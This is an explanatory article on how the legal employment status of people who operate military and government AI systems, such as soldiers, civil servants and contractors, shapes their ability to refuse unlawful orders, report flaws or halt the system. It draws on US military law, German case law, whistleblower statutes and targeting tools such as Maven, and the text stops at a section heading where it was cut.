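# Employment status of AI operators and their duties to refuse orders, report flaws and halt systems

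## What an AI operator is and why employment status matters

An AI operator is a person who runs, supervises or acts on the output of an AI system in use. The developers who built the system are not operators, although one company may employ both. An operator's employment status is the legal relation under which they work, whether as a soldier, a civil servant, a contractor's employee or a self-employed person. It largely determines what they can do about an unlawful order, a faulty system or a system that should be switched off. For the same objection, a soldier could face a court-martial while a contractor's employee may face only dismissal, even if both use the same system.

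In the US military, civilians, contractors and service members often use the same AI systems. When the War Department (2025), as the US defence department now calls itself, launched its general-purpose AI platform GenAI.mil, it promised further models to "all civilians, contractors, and military personnel". Six months later, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) counted more than 1.6 million people who had used the platform. The Maven Smart System, a more specialised tool that Palantir builds for finding and striking targets, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to an official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Mixed workforces existed before these tools. Government civilians and contractors together made up around one in ten of the people who processed the US Air Force's drone video and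 other surveillance, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015).

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses "operator" more narrowly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system's decisions. This is a sensible description of what an operator should be, but an awkward definition, because it leaves out the people whose authority is in doubt, for whom employment status matters most. For example, it excludes a drone analyst who operates the software but is not allowed to contradict it.

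Operators who think something has gone wrong can refuse an order from someone entitled to give it, or report a flaw to a superior or to somebody outside the chain of command, such as an inspector. They can also halt the system, either by stopping it altogether or by overriding its output. A refusal removes one person from the work, and a superior can often find a replacement. A report leaves the system running until the recipient acts. Shutting the system down takes effect at once, but it affects everyone who relies on the system, including people for whom it was working properly.

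### Who gives the orders, and who can punish or dismiss

| Status | Who gives the orders | Who can punish | Who can end the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service member | Superiors in rank | The commander, or a court-martial | The armed service, or a court-martial |
| Civil servant | A supervisor in the agency | The agency | The agency, through civil service procedures |
| Contractor's employee | The company, within the terms of its contract | The company; a commander can also suspend access to a base | The company |
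| Self-employed contractor | The client, within the terms of the contract | Nobody, in the disciplinary sense; the client can withhold payment or sue | The client, by ending the contract |

A sergeant's single chain of command holds all of this power. The officer who gives an order can start proceedings against the sergeant for disobeying it, and the sergeant cannot simply resign, since an enlistment runs for a fixed term. A civil servant can resign, and if one stays and disobeys, the matter ordinarily goes to the agency's managers and personnel office, who must follow a set procedure before suspending or removing anyone.

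The officer who runs the shift depends on the work of a contractor's employee but is not that employee's boss. Under the U.S. Army, Marine Corps and Navy's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operational Contract Support* (2025), commanders do not have the same authority over contractor personnel as over their own troops. They can give directions on security, bar a person from a base or suspend a clearance. For most other things they have to go through the contracting officer, the only US official who can bind the government to a contract or change one. The contracting officer can make the company remove and replace, at its own expense, an employee who interferes with the mission. The company can then find that person other work or dismiss them. If the employee works for a subcontractor, there is another company to go through, because the government has no contract with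 the subcontractor and cannot direct it.

Military criminal law applies to some contractor personnel who accompany US forces abroad. According to the same doctrine, it normally covers them only for serious crimes of the kind civilian courts also try. Purely military offences, such as desertion or disrespect to a senior officer, do not apply to them.

Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that command culture did more than the law to limit the use of contractors, because commanders "feel they have authority over" a person in uniform. An analyst working for a contractor at Hurlburt Field, an air base in Florida, described a different kind of control, the knowledge that "you can get fired". It isn't obvious which of these makes refusal harder, since the sergeant has more to fear from a court but the contractor's employee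 can be removed much more quickly.

### Four questions about saying no

Arguments about whether an operator "could have said no" tend to run four questions together.

1. Must the operator refuse? An operator has a duty to refuse when the law forbids carrying out the order and attaches a penalty to doing so. The best-known case is a soldier who receives a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary sense and understanding.
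2. May the operator refuse? Under a permission to refuse, refusal is no offence and no breach of contract, though nothing requires it.
3. Does anything protect an operator who refuses? Protection from retaliation is a rule that bars punishment or dismissal for refusing, reporting or halting, and that gives the operator a remedy if the employer retaliates anyway.
4. Can the operator in fact stop the system? This takes authority to halt, which is the recognised power to stop or override a system without first obtaining consent. It also takes a control that works and is within reach.

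These questions are largely independent of one another. The law can punish an operator for obeying an order and still offer no remedy when the employer retaliates for a refusal. An operator can also have the recognised power to stop a system but good reason to fear using it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) addresses that fear by recommending a formal mechanism that lets operators halt an entire system "without risk of reprisal". But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and operators cannot enforce it.

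An American airstrike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010 shows how far the answers can differ. No AI was involved, but AI tools now do some of this kind of work. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that an employee of the contractor SAIC led six enlisted video analysts at Hurlburt Field as they watched three vehicles approach US troops. She typed their observations into a chat channel for the drone's pilot in Nevada, who passed them to the soldiers on the ground. She reported men with "possible weapons". She also reported children, but later reclassified them as adolescents after judging them to be between 7 and 13 years old. At one point she reported that the vehicles had turned away. An Army captain called in the strike, which killed at least 15 people in what turned out to be a civilian convoy.

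Nobody had ordered the analyst to do anything plainly unlawful, so she had no order that she was obliged to refuse. If she had walked out, she would have risked her job but not a charge of desertion. Her protection was doubtful. The Army's special operations command later wondered whether a civilian might avoid making a firm call for fear of liability or trouble over the contract, although the investigating general found no sign of this in her case. She had reported what she saw, but it made no difference, and she could not stop the strike herself. She had no direct line to the captain, learned of the attack only later, and told the investigator that second-guessing commanders was not her job.

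People who do this work disagree about the fourth question. One contractor's analyst told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that crews would cut the analysts out entirely when events moved fast. Another said that video analysts could sometimes tell a crew to abort.

### Why oversight needs people who can say no

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does, judges its output and steps in where necessary. If that person cannot withhold agreement, the output will take effect whatever they think of it, and their presence changes little except who gets the blame. Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as part of a car buckles to absorb the force of a crash. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues.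 Operators need a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the agency to override it when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. Employment status bears mainly on agency and intentions, since the EDPS holds that operators have agency only if they do not fear reprisals from their own organisation for overriding the system.

Two of the EDPS's examples support this. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff could have overridden the notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed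 them without proper review.

Oversight can also come from auditors who sample decisions and from a second reviewer who checks the first. The EDPS favours both, but it warns that sampling finds errors after the decisions have taken effect, which is too late if the decision was an airstrike. A second reviewer needs the same freedom to disagree as the first. I think the more serious worry about relying on operators is that people who are free to refuse may judge badly when to refuse.

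The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than a discriminatory one's, and employees tended to put the company's interests first. The freedom to refuse therefore seems necessary for oversight but is clearly not enough.

Having a person involved also matters in war because the law permits force against legitimate targets without requiring it (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025, *Programmed to Obey*). A person can therefore hold back from a lawful attack that a perfectly law-abiding machine might carry out. People have less opportunity to make that choice as fewer of them handle more targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an exercise series in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people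 using Maven matched one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Officers supposedly reviewed every target in the 2026 US campaign against Iran, but *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a researcher who feared that approval could become "a mere formality".

### Three analysts at one desk

In a hypothetical case, three analysts work the same desk at a US air base on different nights: a sergeant, a civilian employee of the defence department and an employee of a contractor. An AI tool labels vehicles in live drone video and ranks them as targets. The analyst on duty confirms or rejects each label, and the confirmed vehicles go to the officers who decide on strikes. All three analysts have the same training and the same controls. These include a menu option that takes the whole tool offline, but nobody has told the analysts who may use it.

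One night the tool flags ambulances. It is daylight where the drone is flying, the markings are clear, and the analyst sees no sign that anyone is using the vehicles to fight. The analyst tells the officer in charge of the shift, who says to carry on, which means confirming the labels and working down the list. The officer is the sergeant's superior in rank and the civilian's supervisor, but the contractor's employee has a supervisor at the company, who is at home asleep.

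The technology in the case is close to what exists. In Maven, as CSIS describes it, computer-vision models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video, human analysts validate the labels, and a user can then order a strike from the same interface. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during a 2019 raid in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

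The hypothetical analysts' task is easier in one respect, because they can see the mistake. If the tool had ranked the vehicles using intercepted phone signals, an analyst might have had nothing to check the ranking against. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, argues that soldiers keep their duty to disobey when an AI system informs an order, but that they need training in how the system reaches its recommendations and procedures for questioning its data.

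The analyst's distance from the attack remains a harder question. The contractor's analyst at Hurlburt Field compared himself to a citizen who tips off armed police. He said he might bear some responsibility, but "I'm not the one shooting". An analyst who confirms the label on an ambulance doesn't fire anything either, and someone else still has to decide on the strike.

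## How military law treats soldiers who refuse orders

Of the three analysts in the ambulance case, only the sergeant could go to prison for refusing to confirm the labels. The Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), the statute that contains most US military criminal law, makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order, so a sergeant who refuses an unlawful one commits no offence. But the sergeant has to decide that night whether to obey, and a judge may not rule on whether the order was lawful until months later.

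### The offences of disobedience

The charge for refusing an order depends mostly on who gave it. Article 90 of the UCMJ covers wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer. The maximum penalty in peacetime is five years' confinement, a dishonourable discharge and the loss of all pay, and in wartime it is death. Article 91 covers enlisted members and warrant officers who wilfully disobey a warrant officer (up to two years' confinement) or a noncommissioned officer such as a sergeant (up to one year). Article 92 covers failure to obey general orders and regulations (up to two years) or other lawful orders (up to six months). The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) collects these rules and the court decisions that interpret them for lawyers who advise troops.

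Under Articles 90 and 91, an order has to be a specific command to a specific person, though it can be phrased with "please." Military courts can be strict about specificity. One found that an order "to train" had too little content to enforce against a recruit, and another found "settle down and be quiet" too ambiguous. The officer in the ambulance case said to carry on, which might be too vague on its own. But courts can hear evidence about what an unclear instruction meant, and everyone on that shift knows the work is confirming labels, so the sergeant probably shouldn't rely on the wording.

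A soldier must comply with an order at once unless it allows for delay, and one who says "no" and makes no move to comply has committed the offence. If the order is to be carried out later, saying in advance that they will disobey is not yet disobedience. An analyst who learns at noon that a target list is coming at midnight has twelve hours to raise doubts, but would have almost no time if the order first came at the console.

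Refusing orders as a group carries more legal risk than refusing alone. Under Article 94, people who refuse orders together, intending to override lawful military authority, commit mutiny, which carries a maximum penalty of death. Analysts who agreed among themselves to stop confirming the tool's labels could face that charge if a prosecutor could prove this intent.

An operator can also violate Article 92 by being too compliant. The article makes dereliction of duty an offence, and a standard operating procedure can create the duty. If the procedure requires analysts to compare each label with the video, a sergeant who clicks through the list without looking may be guilty of negligent dereliction. The maximum is three months' confinement, or 18 months if the negligence leads to death or grievous injury. An analyst who tries hard but still misses an error has a defence, because the article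 does not cover ineptitude.

### Who decides whether an order was lawful

Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, a court-martial can infer that an order to perform a military duty was lawful, and a soldier disobeys such an order "at the subordinate's peril". The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. To be lawful, an order must also come from someone with the authority to give it, serve a military purpose and respect the recipient's legal rights.

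Soldiers have won cases on these grounds, but many of their victories concern private life. The Orders Project lists decisions against orders to report personal finances while on leave, not to write any cheques, and not to drink alcohol before the age of 21. Orders about operations are much harder to challenge. Michael New, an Army specialist, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia. In 2001 the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the highest US military court, ruled against him, agreeing that the uniform order was lawful. It also approved the trial judge's refusal to consider whether the president could lawfully send the troops, which it treated as a political question.

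The military judge decides whether an order was lawful. This is a question of law, so it does not normally go to the panel of service members who act as a jury. Neither a soldier's personal belief that the order was unlawful nor an objection of conscience is a defence. In 1995 the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces ruled against Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army doctor convicted of desertion after she objected to the Gulf War on moral and religious grounds. The court held that the duty to disobey applies only to positive acts so obviously criminal "as to admit of no rational doubt".

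### When obeying is a crime

Soldiers who break the law under orders usually have a defence. They lose it if they knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known, even if they did not.

The best-known application is the trial of Lieutenant William Calley for killing unarmed villagers at My Lai, in South Vietnam, on 16 March 1968. Calley claimed that his company commander had ordered him to kill everyone in the village. The judge told the panel to decide what orders, if any, Calley had acted under. If he might have been ordered to kill unresisting people, the panel had to decide whether he knew the order was unlawful, given his rank, schooling, training and combat experience. If he did not know, it had to decide whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The panel convicted Calley of 22 premeditated murders and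 of assaulting a child with intent to murder. In 1973 the Court of Military Appeals upheld the convictions, holding that a person of any level of intelligence should have recognised such an order as illegal.

The defence department's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit law of war violations", as well as orders they know to be illegal. Its examples of clearly illegal orders are orders to fire on shipwrecked people and to kill defenceless people who have surrendered and are under control. But subordinates need not screen orders for "questionable points of legality", and may presume that an order is lawful unless they specifically know otherwise. The duty also weakens when a subordinate is not competent to judge whether an order breaks the law of war.

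| The order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | An offence, even if the soldier sincerely thought the order unlawful |
| Unlawful, but not plainly so | The soldier has a defence, unless they actually knew | No offence, provided the judge later agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | Obedience is no defence | No offence, and a duty to refuse if the order is to commit a crime |

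In the middle row, a soldier may refuse, but nobody can confirm in advance that the refusal is permitted. The Military Law Task Force of the National Lawyers Guild, a group of lawyers who help troops in this position, warns in its *FAQs on refusing illegal orders* (2025) that "you obey or disobey any order at your peril". Refusing carries the greater legal risk, because soldiers who reasonably but wrongly believe an order is lawful have a defence if they obey it, while those who reasonably but wrongly believe an order is unlawful have none if they refuse. A soldier who is unsure and considers only their own legal position should therefore usually obey.

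The Orders Project suggests that, before refusing, a soldier seek clarification from a higher authority and consider whether the order has a lawful reading. A leader told to shoot protesters in the legs, for example, might instead tell subordinates to show firmness within the law. The sergeant could ask the officer to confirm outright that the analysts are to label marked ambulances as targets. The officer would then have to withdraw the order or make it far more explicit. The sergeant can also complain to an inspector general or to Congress, with some protection under military whistleblower law, but neither is likely to act before the shift ends.

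An order to fire on the ambulances would belong in the bottom row of the table. An order to confirm a label is harder to place, because the officers who decide on strikes may still catch the mistake. But the sergeant knows that confirmed labels go to those officers, and deliberately sending them a mislabelled ambulance looks a lot like helping with an unlawful attack. The argument for refusing is strong, but not as simple as in Calley's case.

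Taking the whole tool offline would be riskier than declining to confirm the label. In Haiti in 1994, Captain Lawrence Rockwood disagreed with his superiors' decision not to inspect the National Penitentiary immediately, and went to inspect it himself. He had already complained to an inspector general, but a court-martial convicted him, and the highest military court affirmed the conviction in 1999. His concern may have been justified, but the law on refusing unlawful orders did not authorize him to act on his own.

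### Australian, international and German rules

Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 excuses a member who obeyed an unlawful order if the member "did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to have known" that it was unlawful. This resembles the American defence, but it turns on what the particular member should have known. According to Walker-Munro, that depends partly on the member's rank and experience and on whether there was an emergency. An experienced analyst who understands how a targeting tool fails could therefore have less of an excuse than a new recruit doing the same job. American law has a similar effect, because a court can use a soldier's training as evidence of what the soldier actually knew.

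Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test for the defence of superior orders. The accused must show that they had a legal obligation to obey, that they did not know the order was unlawful, and that the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The article covers orders from civilian superiors as well as military ones. A contractor's employee might still struggle to use the defence, because an officer who is not their employer may have no legal power to command them.

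Germany gives soldiers more room to refuse orders than the United States does. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* says that a US soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, whereas German practice requires orders to respect human dignity and be of "use for service". This summary of the US position is a little too narrow, since refusing any unlawful order is no offence if the judge agrees that it was unlawful, but a soldier can safely rely on that only when the order is clearly unlawful.

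Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act distinguishes orders a soldier may refuse from orders a soldier must refuse. A soldier does not commit disobedience by refusing an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. If carrying out the order would be a crime, the soldier must not obey it. A soldier who obeys anyway is culpable only if they recognise the crime or if it is obvious from the circumstances they know. A soldier who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it violates dignity or has no official purpose is not held responsible if they could not have avoided the error and could not reasonably have been expected to use legal remedies against the order first. That test is demanding, but American law has no equivalent for a soldier who misjudges an order's legality.

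### Major Pfaff and the software project

In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff of the German armed forces was working on SASPF, a project to move military administration and logistics onto standard business software. Pfaff believed the US-led invasion of Iraq was illegal. Germany sent no troops to fight there, but it let the US and Britain use its airspace, and German soldiers guarded American bases in Germany. Pfaff asked whether his work might support the war, and his superior could not rule it out. He then refused orders to continue with the project.

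A military disciplinary court found him guilty of disobedience in 2004 and demoted him to captain. Both sides appealed, and the military's disciplinary prosecutor wanted him dismissed. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him altogether.

The judges based their decision on freedom of conscience, which article 4 of Germany's constitution guarantees and which a soldier keeps while in uniform. They did not find that writing logistics software was a crime, or that the orders were manifestly unlawful. The constitution separately gives people the right to refuse armed military service, but Pfaff could object to this work without becoming a conscientious objector to all war. He did have to show that he had made a serious moral decision, one so binding that he could not act against it without grave inner distress, and the court found his account credible.

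The legality of the war still mattered, and the judges examined it at length. They found serious objections under international law to both the invasion and Germany's support for it, and treated these as showing that Pfaff's conflict of conscience was real and had a reasonable basis. Once a soldier had shown such a conflict, the armed forces had to look for a way to avoid it, for example by offering other work. The court also said that German soldiers owe thinking obedience rather than unconditional obedience.

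Pfaff's position was close to that of many AI operators. He fired nothing and chose no targets, and even his superiors were unsure of the connection between his software and any attack. He would almost certainly have lost under the American rules, because the order concerned military work, no crime was apparent, and US courts had already rejected conscience as a defence and declined to judge the legality of a deployment.

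The judgment has limits as a model for human oversight. It protected a man whose conscience would not let him take part, but it gave him no power over the project, which could continue with someone else. The case also involved a planned office task for which a replacement was possible. If someone objects in the last minute before a strike, there may be nobody to take over and no time to test whether the objection is sincere. The judgment may also not cover an analyst who only suspects that the data is wrong, since that is not necessarily a crisis of conscience.

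### When the illegality is in the data

At My Lai, Calley could see the people he was killing, but when an order relies on an AI system, the fact that makes it unlawful may be in data that the soldier cannot see. For example, the system may list a house as an enemy command post because it matched an old phone number to the wrong person. The order to attack looks the same as an order based on good intelligence, so it is not manifestly unlawful to the soldier who receives it.

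The American rules then excuse almost everyone who handles the order. The soldier doesn't know about the error, and an ordinary person wouldn't either. Someone who can't inspect the model may also not be competent to judge its output. The officer who gave the order may have relied on the same list. Somebody may still be responsible for buying, testing or approving the system, but that doesn't help the operator decide whether to refuse.

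An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes how such a decision might feel. At 2.47 am, a commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a reported confidence of 0.94. The commander has never met the ally's intelligence staff, who spent 16 hours building a picture of the target's movements. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, puts a question to the ally's staff, and then authorises the strike. It goes well, but the commander is still thinking about it six months later.

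The confidence score makes "manifestly unlawful" an awkward test here. If the score is accurate, about six in every hundred such recommendations are wrong, but nobody at the console can tell which, so no single order to act on a score of 0.94 is plainly illegal. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including checking the target, but it does not require certainty. An honest mistake after proper checks need not be a crime.

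An operator may be able to see that a check is missing even when they cannot see the error. The sergeant might not know why the tool ranked a house first, but would know that nobody had looked at the video. It is therefore easier for an operator to recognise that an instruction to confirm every label without looking is improper than to recognise a bad label. Such an instruction is still not necessarily "clearly illegal", because a short check may sometimes be all that is feasible.

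To deal with hidden errors, Walker-Munro proposes that the duty to disobey requires soldiers to be aware that they might receive an unlawful order, especially where autonomous systems are involved, and to be willing to ask whether it is lawful. If an order is ambiguous, they must ask for clarification, and if they get none, they must act within the laws of armed conflict. To disobey, a soldier needs a good reason to think that the facts make the order unlawful, and moral disagreement is not enough.

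To make such questions useful, Walker-Munro wants soldiers to have reasonable ways to validate the system's output before anyone issues an order. Observers on the ground, aircraft or satellites could check an uncrewed system's reports. A tool's past reliability would not replace these checks. The duty to ask would be less urgent for orders that involve no force, but soldiers would have more time to ask. They should still do so, because a wrong recommendation during a flood rescue could leave people to drown.

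A duty to inquire is better than expecting soldiers to recognize an illegal order immediately, but it depends on someone being able to answer. In the Australian scenario, the commander can question the ally's staff but cannot fully audit the recommendation. A second source may not help if it relies on the same mistaken identification. Asking also uses up some of the 90 seconds. American law adds another obstacle, because subordinates need not screen orders and are generally expected to comply immediately. The duty would work much better in the US with an explicit rule that a prompt, relevant question is not disobedience.

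The Cove suggests procedures that would make questioning the AI's recommendation routine. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second authority would have to approve riskier strikes. The legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. These steps would spare a junior soldier from having to invent an objection, but they take time. The Cove also proposes a flag for suspect training data, which is weaker because it changes the paperwork and triggers a later review but doesn't stop the strike.

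Operators may also trust the machine too much to question its recommendations. The Cove cites reports that Israeli personnel approved recommendations from Lavender, a system used in Gaza, after about 20 seconds. Israel's military disputes that reporting and describes Lavender as a database that helps human analysts. If the reports are right, a court would have difficulty applying the "ordinary sense" test, because it had become ordinary for operators to hardly question the tool.

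Grimal and Pollard ask whether a machine should refuse a human's orders. They propose a future AI system that would keep checking the target and the proportionality of an attack, as well as signs that revenge or self-preservation was driving the commander's decision. It would reject orders that failed these tests. They compare it to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error. Such a machine might well have stopped Calley. It would be much less able to catch an error in its own data, such as a wrong phone number. Anti-stall systems can also fail, as the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max in 2019 showed.

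### A wider right to disobey

In *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), Ellen Nohle argues that soldiers can invoke too few of the legal rules that bind their governments. Governments must follow rules against aggression, rules requiring the legislature to approve some military action, and rules protecting human dignity in war. According to Nohle, US soldiers can in effect rely only on the dignity rules, so they can refuse to shoot prisoners but have no safe way to challenge an order to join an illegal invasion. She proposes giving soldiers a right, enforceable in court, to refuse orders that they "honestly and reasonably believe" to be beyond the legal powers of whoever gave them.

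The usual objection to letting soldiers refuse orders is that armies cannot work if soldiers choose which orders to follow. Fighting together requires people to act against their own interest, and a debate in the middle of an operation could get others killed. Another objection is that, in a democracy, soldiers who refuse the government's orders may be substituting their own politics for the voters' choice.

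Nohle replies that military effectiveness is valuable only when the action is lawful, and that soldiers who enforce legal limits on a president support democratic control. She also cites psychological research which found that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and superiors, and that people tend to obey even without a legal duty. If so, few soldiers would use a wider right to refuse orders.

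This reply is more convincing about how many soldiers would refuse than about which ones would. Terry Lakin, an Army doctor, refused to deploy because he doubted that Barack Obama had been born in the US. Nohle's test would not protect him, since his belief was not reasonable. But a commander would still have lost a doctor before the court ruled, and a wider right might encourage others like him. The test therefore depends mainly on how judges apply the word "reasonably", and they would have to be willing to rule on questions they have so far avoided.

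The proposal would help AI operators if it also covered reasonable mistakes about the facts of an attack. An analyst who had good grounds to think that the vehicles were ambulances would then be safe even if they were in fact carrying fighters. That would remove much of the imbalance in the current American rule. It would not help an analyst who cannot see the relevant data and so has no grounds for suspicion.

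### The dispute over the "illegal orders" video

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress released a video for US troops. In it, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "You can refuse illegal orders." Kelly stated the law correctly but left out the soldier's main difficulty, which is that nobody can be sure an order is illegal until a judge rules on it.

President Donald Trump called the video "seditious behavior" and demanded that the lawmakers stand trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight* reports. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, censured Kelly in a letter, accusing him of undermining the chain of command and counselling disobedience. Hegseth also opened a review of Kelly's retirement grade, which could reduce his rank and pension. Kelly sued, arguing that the government was punishing him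 for political speech.

On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction that temporarily stopped the Pentagon from disciplining Senator Mark Kelly (Michigan Public, 2026). Leon wrote that the officials had "trampled on Senator Kelly's First Amendment freedoms". The government appealed later that month (OPB, *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment*, 2026).

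Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 7 May. The government's lawyer argued that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions showed that he had been counselling troops to disobey lawful orders. He also argued that a retired officer who wants none of the obligations of military membership must give up the benefits (Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*). Judge Karen Henderson was more sympathetic to the government, reasoning that if retired officers can face a court-martial, they can face lesser penalties too. Judge Cornelia Pillard pointed out that "there are no cases" on the speech rights of retired service members (Reason, 2026).

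The lawsuit concerns what a retired officer may say, so a win for Kelly would not make it safer for a sergeant to refuse an order. Serving officers have much less freedom to speak. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*, Christopher Burne, a former chief lawyer of the Air Force, notes that active-duty officers may not use contemptuous speech against the president, but he regards retirees as free citizens. If the government wins, troops may hear less about the rules on unlawful orders from retired officers who know them well.

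Troops also depend on military lawyers, whose independence became an issue in 2025. That February, Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and moved to replace the Navy's, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The presumption that orders are lawful makes most sense when somebody has checked them before they reach a sergeant. If lawyers become less willing to object, more bad orders will be presumed lawful, although the removals alone do not show that legal advice on particular strikes got worse. A provision in the Senate's 2026 defence bill would require an examination of the Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian roles (Novelly (2026), in *Pentagon's use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed*).

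Most American troops seem to know that they have a duty to disobey illegal orders. In June 2025, several months before the video, the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab surveyed 818 active-duty service members. Only 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. The researchers concluded that about four in five understood the duty. Refusing a superior is harder than answering a survey, so the figure is weaker evidence of how many would actually disobey.

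The survey also asked troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. About a quarter described orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. The most common specific example was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned, while 15% gave others such as torturing prisoners. Troops can recognise orders like these from the wording alone. An order to strike the next target on a ranked list might also harm civilians, but troops could not tell that from its wording.

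## How civil service rules treat officials who refuse instructions

The civilian analyst in the ambulance case faces no court-martial for refusing to confirm the labels, but the defence department can suspend or fire the analyst for insubordination. For most of the civil service's history, US law would have allowed this even if the order was unlawful. Since 1989 a statute has protected some civil servants who refuse, but they may wait years to learn whether it protects them.

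### "Obey now, grieve later"

Under the old rule, federal employees had to carry out an order and challenge it afterwards, usually through a grievance procedure. The case for this is much like the case for military obedience, with the added point that a later ruling can often undo the damage. In 1987 the Senior Executives Association, which represents top civil servants, urged Congress to keep the rule except in life-threatening situations, though even that exception might have covered the ambulances.

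Congress rejected the rule in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Section 2302(b)(9)(D) of title 5 of the US Code barred officials from punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require the employee "to violate a law". The ban covers threats as well as dismissal, demotion, transfer, poor performance ratings and any other significant change in duties. Few employees used this protection, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Follow the Rules Act* (2017).

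In 2013 a supervisor told Timothy Rainey, a State Department official who oversaw a contract for training in Africa, to make the contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. Rainey refused because he thought the order would breach the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for contracts, and the supervisor took the contract work away from him. In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that he had no protection, because the rule protecting officials who refuse to break "a law" covered only statutes and he had refused to break a regulation.

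The judges relied on *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, which the Supreme Court had decided the year before. An air marshal had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights, and the Supreme Court ruled for him because only a regulation prohibited the disclosure and a regulation was not a "law". The appeals court read the word just as narrowly and ruled against Rainey. It admitted that Rainey's policy arguments had some force, but said only Congress could widen the statute.

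In 2017 Congress passed the Follow the Rules Act, which extended the protection to orders that would "require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". The change matters for AI operators because few statutes say how an official must check a system's output, while regulations and internal procedures are more likely to. It is less clear whether every handbook or White House memorandum on AI counts as a "rule".

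### Which refusals the statute protects

The statute's text suggests that an official who refuses an order has to be right about the law. The neighbouring clause on reporting wrongdoing protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that there has been a violation, but Congress left those words out of the clause on refusal. A civil servant who makes a reasonable mistake may therefore be in much the same position as a soldier who does. Joshua Gotbaum and Sean O'Keefe, two former senior officials, point out in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (2026) that a tribunal, not the employee, makes the final decision. They also say that the oath of office arguably requires civil servants to refuse illegal orders. The statute itself imposes no such duty, so an official who obeys an illegal order does not violate it.

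The order must also require *the individual* to break a rule. The department could argue that confirming a label breaks no rule, since other people decide on the strike. The analyst would have a stronger case if a binding procedure required accurate labels, because the officer would then be ordering the analyst to break it personally. An analyst who merely thinks the tool makes too many mistakes probably has no case, because policy disagreements do not count and bad software is not necessarily illegal.

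The statute does not cover some civil servants who work with AI. It excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. Two civilians at different agencies could therefore confirm the same labels on the same kind of software, but only one of them could use section 2302(b)(9)(D). The section protects the person who refuses but gives nobody the authority to halt the tool.

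### How a claim proceeds

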